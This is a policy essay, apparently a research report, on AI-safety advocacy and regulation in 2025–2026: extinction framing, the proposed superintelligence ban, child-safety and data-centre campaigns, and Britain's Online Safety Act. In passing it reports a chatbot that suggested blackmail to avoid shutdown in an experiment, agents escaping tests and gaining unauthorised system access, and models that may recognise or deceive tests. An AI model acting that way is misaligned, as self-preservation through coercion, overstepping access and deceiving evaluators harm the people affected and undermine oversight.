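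Others worry that politicians will believe the warning and draw the wrong conclusion. Musk helped to found OpenAI partly because he feared AI, and people worried about safety founded Anthropic. A government that learns how powerful superintelligence could be might likewise decide to build it first. ControlAI answers that entrepreneurs and researchers naturally respond by building something, while democratic governments spread decisions among many people and so should be more cautious. Critics reply that politics also produced the atomic bomb. The disagreement is largely about whether officials come to believe that nobody could control a superintelligence. That belief would remove the reason to race, which is strong for officials who think their own country could control one.

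### Credibility and backlash

An advocate who talks about extinction can also lose credibility, especially by exaggerating. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that safety groups began paying online video makers in 2025 and 2026. ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew about 8,000 views in that time, while one paid collaboration brought 1.6 million. Drew Spartz, who runs a popular channel about AI risk, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video drew few viewers until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views. A title like that may be defensible, but it differs from the plain speaking that Soares recommends.

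The newspaper reported that most AI experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers in which the median respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 to 10 percent. These findings are compatible, because a person can take a 5 percent risk very seriously without thinking that disaster is imminent. An advocate can therefore defend the claim that AI might kill everyone more easily than the claim that it soon will.

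Industry figures call safety advocates "doomers". After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was among those who blamed inflammatory rhetoric. One attack is weak evidence about the effect of warnings heard by millions, but it gave opponents a powerful example. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money going to the opposing camps had polarised policymakers when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. Such polarisation could plausibly distract policymakers from present harms, even though experiments suggest that extinction stories don't make the public care less about them.

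Many listeners also ask how a computer program could physically kill people. Smith advises advocates to answer with the example of biological weapons, and describes an angry teenager who uses a superintelligent AI to order a deadly virus from a laboratory. He adds that a group of AI agents might do the same on its own. Many biologists doubt that AI could design such a virus without much better data, and Smith replies that experts often mistake what is hard for humans for what is hard for AI. His advice brings back the misuse frame because a human villain makes the story easier to believe, but it also lets listeners conclude that better policing of laboratories would be enough.

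### The calls to slow down in 2026

Alfour and his colleagues blame the lack of progress partly on experts who voice their fears in private but not in public. Many more of those experts spoke up in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They warned that capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted that warning in September when he called for a pause and a ban, according to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026). He was asking for more than the employees, who had requested only the means to slow down.

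In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said that it and OpenAI were racing to build technology that could destroy humanity. Coxon was soon giving interviews on national television. Hinton had left Google in 2023 with a similar warning, and several researchers had since left OpenAI or Anthropic over safety, but none had drawn as much attention. Smith was not sure why, but suggested that AI solving a famous mathematical problem, the Hugging Face attack or the obvious improvement in AI might have made people more receptive.

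The message had hardly changed since 2023, so the difference in its reception is useful evidence about framing. Events seem to have done more than wording to get people to listen to Coxon. The earlier warnings may still have mattered, because they gave journalists and politicians a ready explanation when AI agents began to escape their tests.

Amodei then published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His two main reasons were the Hugging Face attack and the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help. Musk, Altman and Hassabis quickly agreed. In a second essay in November, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before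 using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

The companies' leaders had a reason to want rules that applied to everyone, because a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals. The signatories of the 2023 pause letter knew this. Smith took the leaders' willingness to accept a slowdown as a sign of sincerity, because it would help smaller competitors catch up. David Sacks called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. Rules that slow the leading companies would be a poor way to protect their lead, but expensive compulsory assessments could burden a newcomer more than an established company.

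Trump rejected the calls. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he told the United Nations on 22 September, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He also planned to create an "AI Force" and appoint an official to lead federal AI policy, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Earlier that month, ten House members from both parties had urged House leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped controlled environments. After talks between Trump and President Xi Jinping of China, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents. In Britain, Burnham's call in November for human control was a response to the government's own institute.

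Insiders who spoke candidly drew attention and prompted detailed proposals, but by early December their candour had not led to a binding American limit on frontier development. The security incidents happened at nearly the same time, so it is impossible to say how much of the attention the insiders would have drawn without them.

A company can talk about extinction without accepting any particular rule. In November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that humanity might lose control of self-improving AI. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should intervene, Common Dreams reported. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein objected to the whole subject, arguing that superintelligence was not coming and that the danger came from the people who control AI. Shlegeris thought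 advocates neglected this danger from powerful users, which can exist alongside the danger of losing control.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders's office cited the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Anthropic's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, and a Meta model had hacked another company after a testing mistake gave it internet access.

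The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, immediately pause work on advanced AI, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would end once the department had its staff and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. The United States would also seek international agreements to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. These agreements are Sanders's answer to the objection that China would carry on, and he compared them to the nuclear treaties that Ronald Reagan negotiated with the Soviet Union.

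Under the bill, some company decision-makers, and individuals acting outside a company, could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Recklessness generally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so prosecutors would not have to prove that an executive wanted to build a superintelligence. A company could lose its authorisation and forfeit assets, or the government could force it to dissolve, which the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The sponsors compared the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

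The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill was still in committee in early November, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027. After the November elections, Sanders urged "the new Democratic majority" to adopt the ban, but Trump could veto it.

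### Where would the line be?

A ban of this kind prohibits AI systems based on their capabilities. Under the crime-control frame, a company can often keep a dangerous model if it checks who uses it. With the ban, neither a hospital with impeccable security nor the government's own scientists could use a prohibited system to design a drug. The ban would be fairer to open-weight developers in one respect, because it would apply equally to closed models with the same capabilities. But society would lose every benefit that only a prohibited system could provide. Supporters accept this loss because they think no safeguard would work.

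Such a rule works only if somebody can tell when a system falls under it. The sponsors changed their definition within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. On the same day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that its new model, Astra, might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the proposed ban on a future danger might have applied to a product that OpenAI had just released. By 23 September, the definition required a system to exceed human performance across most domains, according to the announcement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

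| Proposed line | What falls on the wrong side | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of 3 September | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains or tasks | May include models already in use |
| Bill of 23 September | AI that exceeds people across most domains | Somebody has to decide what counts as a domain |
| The same bill's second test | AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Nobody can safely test for it directly |
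| The same bill's "precursor" list | AI with any one of six warning signs | Current frontier models show some of them |

The word "most" is hard to apply because it depends on how domains are counted. In 2026 AI solved a mathematical problem that had defeated the best human mathematicians for almost a century, as Smith noted in Noahpinion. A regulator who counted mathematics as a single domain would give that result little weight, but could reach a different total by counting each branch separately. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI that can surpass people at all cognitive tasks. That definition avoids counting domains, but it would exclude an extremely dangerous system that was still worse than people at one task, such as writing jokes.

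The precursor list is meant to stop companies before they reach superintelligence, and its warning signs are easier to test for. One is that a system can get round restrictions and hack into computers. Another is that it can automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. But Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors had said today's models could do both. Reason is a libertarian magazine that tends to oppose regulation, but its argument here rests on the sponsors' own words. The bill would forbid people to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, so anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model that could hack into computers might possess an illegal system. The sponsors justify the ban mainly by the danger of extinction, but it would then exclude many of the same models as a strict rule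 against cybercrime.

For the temporary pause, the bill uses a simpler measure, covering systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, and OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably exceeded it. A company can calculate the number before training begins, but the number is a poor guide to what the finished system can do. LawAI, a legal research group that advised California's expert panel on defining frontier models, recommended using such a threshold as an initial filter and combining it with tests of capability, though a model may recognise those tests.

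Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which he thought some Republicans might support. This would leave far more existing systems alone, but legislators would still have to define recursive self-improvement, which the full bill mentions once and never defines. Engineers at AI companies already use AI to write code and run experiments. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Legislators would have to decide whether a doubling is already too much, and whether it matters if a human approves each new model. They would also need to give inspectors access to the laboratories where this work takes place.

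## What happens when advocates speak first of children, jobs and data centres?

In February 2026, less than four months after calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute began a television and online campaign about childhood and work. Hardin (2026) announced in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that the campaign could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. News reports often gave that maximum as the campaign's cost. The institute was spending $1.2 million in North Carolina, according to Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026). It had spent about $210,000 in Maine early in the year on commercials aimed at Republican voters around Bangor and Portland.

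### "Protect What's Human"

The two advertisements, "Hands" and "Wisdom", show children riding bikes, carpenters cutting wood and farmers running their hands over wheat. The narrator says that tools have always made people stronger and faster but never replaced the people who held them. Combs reported in *'Protect what's human'* that one advertisement asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and "first dates that shaped us". On-screen text at the end tells viewers to "regulate AI".

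Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, spoke for the campaign at its launch. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, and she had brought the first American lawsuit against a maker of such chatbots. Garcia could describe something that had happened to her family, whereas the scientists and celebrities who were the main voices for the superintelligence statement could testify to what experts feared.

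| | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Protect What's Human, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | AI that nobody can control | AI that replaces people at work and in family life |
| Main speakers | Scientists, political figures, celebrities | A bereaved mother; workers and parents on screen |
| Demand | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Regulation, including outside tests before release |
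| What companies could still do | Sell and improve less capable AI | Build any system, but release only those that pass |

The institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, told Cardinal & Pine that outside testing before release was the "bare minimum". He compared AI to medicines, which regulators check for effects such as suicidal thoughts. Testers could also look for signs that a model might escape control. But a rule that covers only release would let a company build a dangerous model and use it internally, which the superintelligence statement would forbid.

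The institute still wanted a ban on a race to superintelligence. In March it helped to coordinate *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which includes that ban among principles on child protection, monopolies, privacy and legal liability. The declaration's central phrase, "race to replace", connects these subjects. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, argued that superintelligence could by definition replace every human job, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. So a worker who fears redundancy and a scientist who fears extinction can sign the same text. The signatories included the conservative activist Steve Bannon, a national teachers' union and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

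Some allies changed the emphasis. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, supported the "spirit" of the principles and affirmed the declaration's five general headings. It then added its own policies, including collective bargaining, copyright protection and worker training, with no mention of superintelligence. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition page by an international campaign group, asks people to sign the same declaration but opens with billionaires and goes on to energy and healthcare bills. Neither group took over the campaign, but people who sign through Ekō may expect it to fight for cheaper electricity, and may lose interest if it concentrates on testing frontier models.

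Evidence of what the advertisements achieved is hard to find. Iowa passed a chatbot law in 2026, but so did several states outside the campaign. The institute ran a survey ten days after the launch, but it covered the whole country, so it cannot isolate the effect in five states. In Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely voters chose between opposing statements about AI. Seventy-three percent wanted children protected from manipulative AI, and 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. That four-point gap is much smaller than the one Seismic found between the two subjects when it made people choose which message would move them to act.

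An October poll allows a crude comparison between Iowa and Michigan, where the campaign had started, and Ohio, where it had not. According to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*, 65 percent of likely voters in Iowa, 61 percent in Michigan and 60 percent in Ohio agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival. The differences are small, and there is no earlier poll to show whether Iowans were already more worried. One of the poll's two sponsors also campaigns for AI regulation.

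### The Senate vote on state AI laws

Advocates often cite a vote in July 2025 as proof that campaigning on everyday harms can defeat the AI industry. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wanted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. To fit the measure into President Trump's budget bill, he tied it to federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1.

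That margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the measure once he had lost, and the one senator who voted to keep it, Thom Tillis, opposed the whole budget bill. The head of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said that only hours earlier the moratorium had looked as if it might survive (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

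The outcome depended on Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. On the last weekend she agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that exempted child safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians against AI copies of their voices. On Monday night she abandoned the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole measure. Cruz said his compromise could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support.

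At least five kinds of opponent could claim some credit.

| Opponents | What they did | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Child-safety groups and parents | Garcia wrote to lawmakers; Common Sense Media gathered more than 60,000 signatures | Cruz had offered an exemption for child-safety laws |
| Artists | Country musicians had won the ELVIS Act, which Blackburn defended | Cruz had offered an exemption for this too |
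| State officials | 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected | They had objected for weeks without ending the proposal |
| Conservative populists | Bannon and others called the ban a gift to technology companies | Private pressure on senators is hard to trace |
| AI safety groups | Americans for Responsible Innovation helped to organise 130 advocacy groups and 260 state legislators | The group reported its own contribution |

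Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) identifies Blackburn's main motives as her support for Tennessee's AI laws and her long campaign for children's online safety. She said publicly that the compromise could let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". When a reporter asked why the deal had fallen apart, however, she did not explain, according to StateScoop. Child safety and artists were probably important to her decision, but this doesn't show that either would have been enough without the governors or Bannon.

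Money also mattered. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), Cruz's measure put conditions on $500 million for AI, but campaigners warned that states which regulated AI could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband programme. A rural senator could oppose the measure on those grounds without having any view on AI.

The abandoned compromise shows the danger of relying on allies with a narrower concern. Cruz offered exemptions for laws protecting children and musicians, but none for laws on frontier models. Reason Foundation's *Next steps after the Senate rejected an AI regulation moratorium* concluded that the revised text would probably have blocked a new version of SB 1047. If child-safety groups and artists had accepted the compromise, they might have kept most of what they wanted while AI safety groups lost the chance to pass state laws. But even exempt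 laws could not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, so all the groups had an interest in defeating the deal. California passed SB 53 that September.

The victory also hurt the child-safety cause. Blackburn was the lead Republican sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to make online platforms protect children. An industry lobbyist told Axios that her break with Cruz, whose committee handles technology bills, had "frozen whatever momentum was left". Technology lobbyists have reason to say this, but Axios heard similar worries from sources close to the situation.

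The coalition soon had to fight again. In November 2025, after reports that lawmakers might add a similar ban to a military funding bill, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it (Michigan Attorney General, *AG Nessel Pushes Back on Potential State AI Law Ban*, 2025). President Trump later ordered the Justice Department to form a taskforce to sue states over AI laws it considered too onerous. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports rules for frontier models, still led with other subjects. When a Massachusetts Democrat worked on a bill to override many state laws, the group's advertisements stressed risks to children and civil rights (MacKenzie, *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*).

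### Limits on companion chatbots

California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots, AI systems that act as a friend, partner or confidant, to tell users that they are not talking to a human. Governor Newsom signed the law in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Operators must also have safeguards against harmful uses and publish the details on their websites, according to the law firm Taft. For users they know to be children, operators must also provide reminders to take a break and measures against sexual content.

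On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging suicide. He feared that it could amount to a ban on children using such products at all. As with the frontier AI bills, he signed the bill that left companies free to release their products.

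The federal GUARD Act would go further than SB 243. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in October 2025. Their original text would ban companion chatbots for everyone under 18 and require companies to verify users' ages. Like Sanders's bill on superintelligence, the GUARD Act will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

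States have moved faster than the federal government. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon had passed chatbot laws in 2026 by mid-June, when Fortune (2026) described a "regulatory vacuum" at the federal level. These include states run by each party. State officials are also using older laws. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law in October, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors.

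However, a law meant to protect children can still leave gaps. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared similar bills in six states and found that all but one exempted chatbots built into another service, so a teenager using a chatbot inside a larger app could go unprotected. Sam Hiner, who runs the Young People's Alliance, feared that legislators would feel they had "fixed the problem" while children remained exposed.

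These laws limit which AI is acceptable by age and social role. An age limit also affects adults, because a company can't enforce it reliably without checking their ages too. An adult who wants to discuss an illness or an affair in private may have to show identification first. A child-safety rule can therefore remove anonymous access, just as a rule against criminals can. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, argues that the constitution protects conversations with chatbots, and objects to blanket age checks, fixed time limits and compulsory lockouts.

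Limits based on social role are harder to apply, because the user partly decides what the role is. A 15-year-old might ask a general-purpose assistant for help with algebra and later tell it about a broken friendship, even if its maker never advertised it as a companion. A law that covers only products sold as companions would miss the second conversation, while one that covers any system able to hold that conversation could restrict a useful tutor.

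One alternative is to regulate chatbot design for users of all ages. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law written by the privacy group and two consumer organisations, treats chatbots as products, so a company would be responsible for a design that encourages dependence, even in adults. This approach requires less identification of users. But it still assumes that a company runs the chatbot, so it works poorly when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home as a companion.

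SB 243 and similar laws address a real danger that warnings about extinction leave out, but they do little about loss of control. The agent that broke into Medicare's portal was not a companion chatbot, and a company could meet every requirement on disclosure and self-harm while training a model that deceives its testers. Rules on outside testing could cover both dangers, but only if legislators define harm to include more than the kind of case that prompted them to act.

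### Opposition to data centres

People who live near a planned data centre usually object to its effect on electricity bills, water or land. These objections have become useful in elections. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, reported that Democrats won in November 2025 wherever they campaigned on AI limits, and that several had called for companies to pay more for the energy their data centres use. Democrats did well generally that month, so campaigning on AI may have helped them little.

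Republicans have taken up the subject too. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, supported restrictions on building data centres, while Bernie Sanders wanted to stop all new ones, according to Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’*. In early 2026 Maine's legislators considered a moratorium. At the time, one data centre was under construction in Aroostook County and another was still only proposed in Sanford, while companies' plans for Wiscasset and Lewiston had not gone ahead.

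The AI industry took the opposition seriously enough to fund a response. Leading the Future set up a separate political committee, Building the Future, to support data centres. The new committee spent $400,000 on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, and the wider network spent more than $4.1 million on her campaign. She lost, even though the state is heavily Republican. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* called her defeat one of the year's biggest surprises, but the result does not show how many people based their vote on data centres.

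Advocates worried about catastrophe need to know what would change if the local campaigners won.

| Demand | How a company could respond | Likely effect on dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the full cost of electricity and water | Pay, and keep building | Almost none, unless the cost stops a project |
| Reject one site | Build in another town | A short delay |
| Halt construction across a state | Build in another state or country | A longer delay for some projects |
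| Halt construction across the country | Use existing data centres and build abroad | Slower growth in American computing power |

A delay may be shorter than it looks, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power. If local opposition left a company with 10 percent less computing power than it planned, and better methods halved the amount needed for a given capability every year, the company would reach that capability only about eight weeks late. With half the planned computing power, it would be a year late. Safety researchers could use the time, but the delay itself would not make the company test its models or prevent its agents from breaking into other people's computers.

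A construction halt is also poorly targeted. It affects both a hospital's image-reading software and an AI company's most dangerous experiment, because both may need the same data centres. Existing data centres would become more valuable, which would favour the companies that own them. Advocates could ask for something closer to their own concern, such as making permission for the largest sites depend on outside safety tests. Local residents might support that condition, but it would not lower their electricity bills, and a town council cannot judge whether a frontier model is safe.

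### Leicht's case against a popular movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht expected problems like these. He wrote it when more safety groups were trying to organise the public, shortly before Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025.

Leicht first argues that experts still don't know which rules would do most to make advanced AI safe, and that the answer changes as companies change how they build it. A small group of specialists can drop an outdated proposal, but members of a mass movement may see a change of demand as betrayal. Leicht gave the example of a threshold of 10^25 operations, which he considered unworkable by 2025. A year later, Sanders's bill used that threshold for its temporary pause. Leicht also noted that road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count deaths on the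 road. AI safety campaigners have no comparable way to measure whether the risk of extinction has fallen.

Speaking first of children, jobs and data centres makes movement capture more likely. People rarely join a movement because of a technical argument about misalignment, so organisers appeal to anger about jobs, the environment or large companies. Campaigns on these issues have clearer demands and more visible victories, and the issues can gradually become the movement's real purpose. Politicians can then satisfy the members with a law that "regulates AI" but barely affects the dangers the founders cared about. The exemptions in state chatbot bills suggest such laws can disappoint even the people they are supposed to help.

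Leicht also worried that organised support would look manufactured. He credited the Senate vote partly to lawmakers' belief that the public opposition was genuine. If safety donors had visibly built that opposition, he argued, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed it. He acknowledged that PauseAI had taken part, but thought its contribution was tiny compared with Bannon's.

The vote does not support him entirely. Americans for Responsible Innovation says it helped collect 25,000 petitions and organised a press conference for Republican state lawmakers. Cruz complained about "outside interests", but the Senate rejected his measure, perhaps because governors and parents had reasons to oppose it that did not come from donors.

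Staying out of popular politics doesn't prevent the accusation either. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* attacked Encode, the youth-led group, for hiring lobbyists and donating $10,000 to a Utah Republican legislator shortly before he introduced a bill Encode supported. Leicht had recommended Encode as a model because it represents a particular group and works on specific issues. The article objected to ordinary lobbying, which advocates would still do if they gave up protests.

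Leicht's last concern was that moderate groups would take the blame for radical ones. Few people know the difference between a policy institute and a protest group, and the two may share donors. After the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, reporters found that the accused man had apparently posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public online forum over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also reports that the Center for AI Safety parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after just over two weeks. Clips had surfaced of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the words.

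### The case for a broader base

Supporters of a larger movement argue that the present one is too weak. In March 2026, a protest against the AI race in San Francisco attracted between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that AI safety could never match the industry's money and influence without allies who have power of their own, such as workers and voters. He expected Congress to legislate on AI in any case, and to leave out concerns that had no organised constituency. On this view, politicians may ignore the careful expert debate that Leicht compares with a messy movement.

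McCoy also disputed that everyday harms distract from the larger danger. He argued that job losses, surveillance, harm to children and the race to build uncontrollable AI all happen because nobody can hold AI companies to account. If he is right, a law that makes companies answer for their chatbots could help with both the everyday harms and the larger danger. The argument applies best to liability and outside testing. It doesn't apply to a ban on AI companions for teenagers or a discount on electricity, because neither would change the companies' power over frontier models.

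The November 2026 elections gave this side some encouragement. Public First, a political network that supports stricter AI regulation, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won, according to NDTV Profit. One was Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. Leading the Future won a higher share of its races, 41 of 48, but many of those wins were in safe seats. An exit poll found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good.

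Money played a large part in these results, so they are poor evidence for a mass movement. Public First's donors include Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In the October poll of Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters of voters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received money from committees backed by AI companies or their executives. That could hurt Public First's candidates as well as its opponents'. A membership organisation with many small donors would be less exposed to this criticism if it did not also depend on the same few funders.

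### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

The radical flank effect is the influence of a movement's most extreme members on its moderates. Leicht accepted that it is often positive, as long as the public can tell the groups apart. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested it in two online experiments with 2,772 people, published in 2022. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal-rights or climate movement and a second group whose behaviour the researchers varied. When the second group used radical tactics such as destroying property, participants supported the moderate group more, because it seemed reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

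In a British study, Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental organisation. The researchers did not control who heard about the protests, so something else may explain part of the link.

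Neither result transfers easily to AI safety. PauseAI has a radical demand but peaceful tactics, and in the experiments radical demands alone did not help moderate groups. Violence might make a policy institute look reasonable in an online survey, but it endangers people, and opponents can blame the whole movement for it. Friends of the Earth also had half a century to establish a separate identity, while most voters could not name an AI safety organisation.

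The separation that Leicht considered essential has since weakened. In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which had dismissed Sherman the year before, supported a campaign in which online video makers with more than 300 million combined subscribers asked their followers to sign a call for a global slowdown through international agreements. Hearing from thousands of these viewers gives legislators a reason to read the center's research, though those who dislike the videos now have a reason to distrust it.

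## Do narrow early wins lead to broader rules or block them?

Most AI laws that advocates have won so far are narrow. They ban nudify apps, make companion chatbots remind children to take breaks, or require a few large companies to publish safety plans. An advocate who wants strict control of frontier models might welcome such a law as a first step, or fear that legislators will consider the matter settled.

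The hopeful view, that narrow early wins lead to broader rules, draws on research into policy feedback, the effect of an existing law on later politics. A new law often creates an agency whose staff become experts on the problem, and people who benefit from the law organise to defend it. The political scientist Andrea Campbell studied this effect in Social Security, the American state pension. As the programme grew, older people became more politically active, especially the poorer people who depended on it most, and politicians found the programme harder to cut. An agency can also work on problems outside its official description, as Britain's AI Security Institute did when it kept working on loss of control.

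The pessimistic view draws on path dependence, the tendency of early choices to become harder to reverse as people build on them. Companies design products around the first legal definitions and officials organise their departments around them, so both would have to redo work if the definitions changed. Stix and Maas (2021) applied this idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They expected framings, public perceptions and interests to harden as the field matured, so the earliest descriptions of the problem would have a lasting influence. A first law may also satisfy the public and leave few people to campaign for a second.

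The same law can both lead to broader rules and block them. For example, a child-safety agency may gain powers for years and never examine whether a frontier model deceives its testers.

### Britain's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act grew largely out of concern for children. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old, died in 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm on social media. Her father campaigned for regulation, and in 2022 a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. Parliament passed the Act in October 2023. It made social media companies and search engines responsible for dealing with illegal content and protecting children, and let the communications regulator, Ofcom, fine them up to 10 percent of their turnover.

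The Act has since grown quickly. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) describes two laws from April 2026 that added duties and gave ministers new powers. Further measures followed in the summer and autumn.

| Extension | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Removal of intimate images within 48 hours of a report | Passed in April |
| Automatic detection of known intimate images | Ofcom has expected this, or something equally effective, since 30 September |
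| Ban on social media for under-16s | First regulations due by the end of the year, ban due in spring 2027 |
| Protection against nude images on children's devices | Government preparing a bill |
| Duties for AI chatbots | Ministers have the power to impose them |

The hopeful theory fits much of this history. Ofcom's representatives told a House of Lords committee that they wanted to go further, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026). The law's supporters also kept asking for more. When ministers announced a crackdown on chatbots in February, the head of the NSPCC, a children's charity, called it a "welcome downpayment" and asked for a new Online Safety Act, according to PC Gamer's *'No platform gets a free pass'* (2026).

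The Act's treatment of chatbots fits both theories. It was written for search engines and services where users see each other's posts. It did not cover a chatbot that talked only to its user, did not search several websites and did not produce pornography. Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026) explains that Ofcom could investigate xAI's chatbot Grok only because it was part of a social network. Ofcom might not have been able to investigate an identical chatbot on its own website.

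The old definitions had left a gap, but ministers had an existing law to amend. They obtained the power to close the gap about three months after the Grok scandal, whereas the original Act took more than two years to go from draft to law. They have been slower to use that power. In late November, Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* still described stronger chatbot regulation as a government plan. By then, 81 percent of children aged 8 to 17 said they had used a chatbot in the past six months.

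However, nearly all of this growth has followed the original concern. The new power over AI services covers illegal AI-made content and the use of AI to commit certain serious offences. It seems not to cover an agent like the one that broke into Medicare's portal, which had no criminal user. *Online Safety* (2026), in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, shows that the minister Lisa Nandy set out her next steps on 8 September, and that the next item of business that afternoon was artificial superintelligence. But the government's separate plan for binding rules on the most powerful models had stalled.

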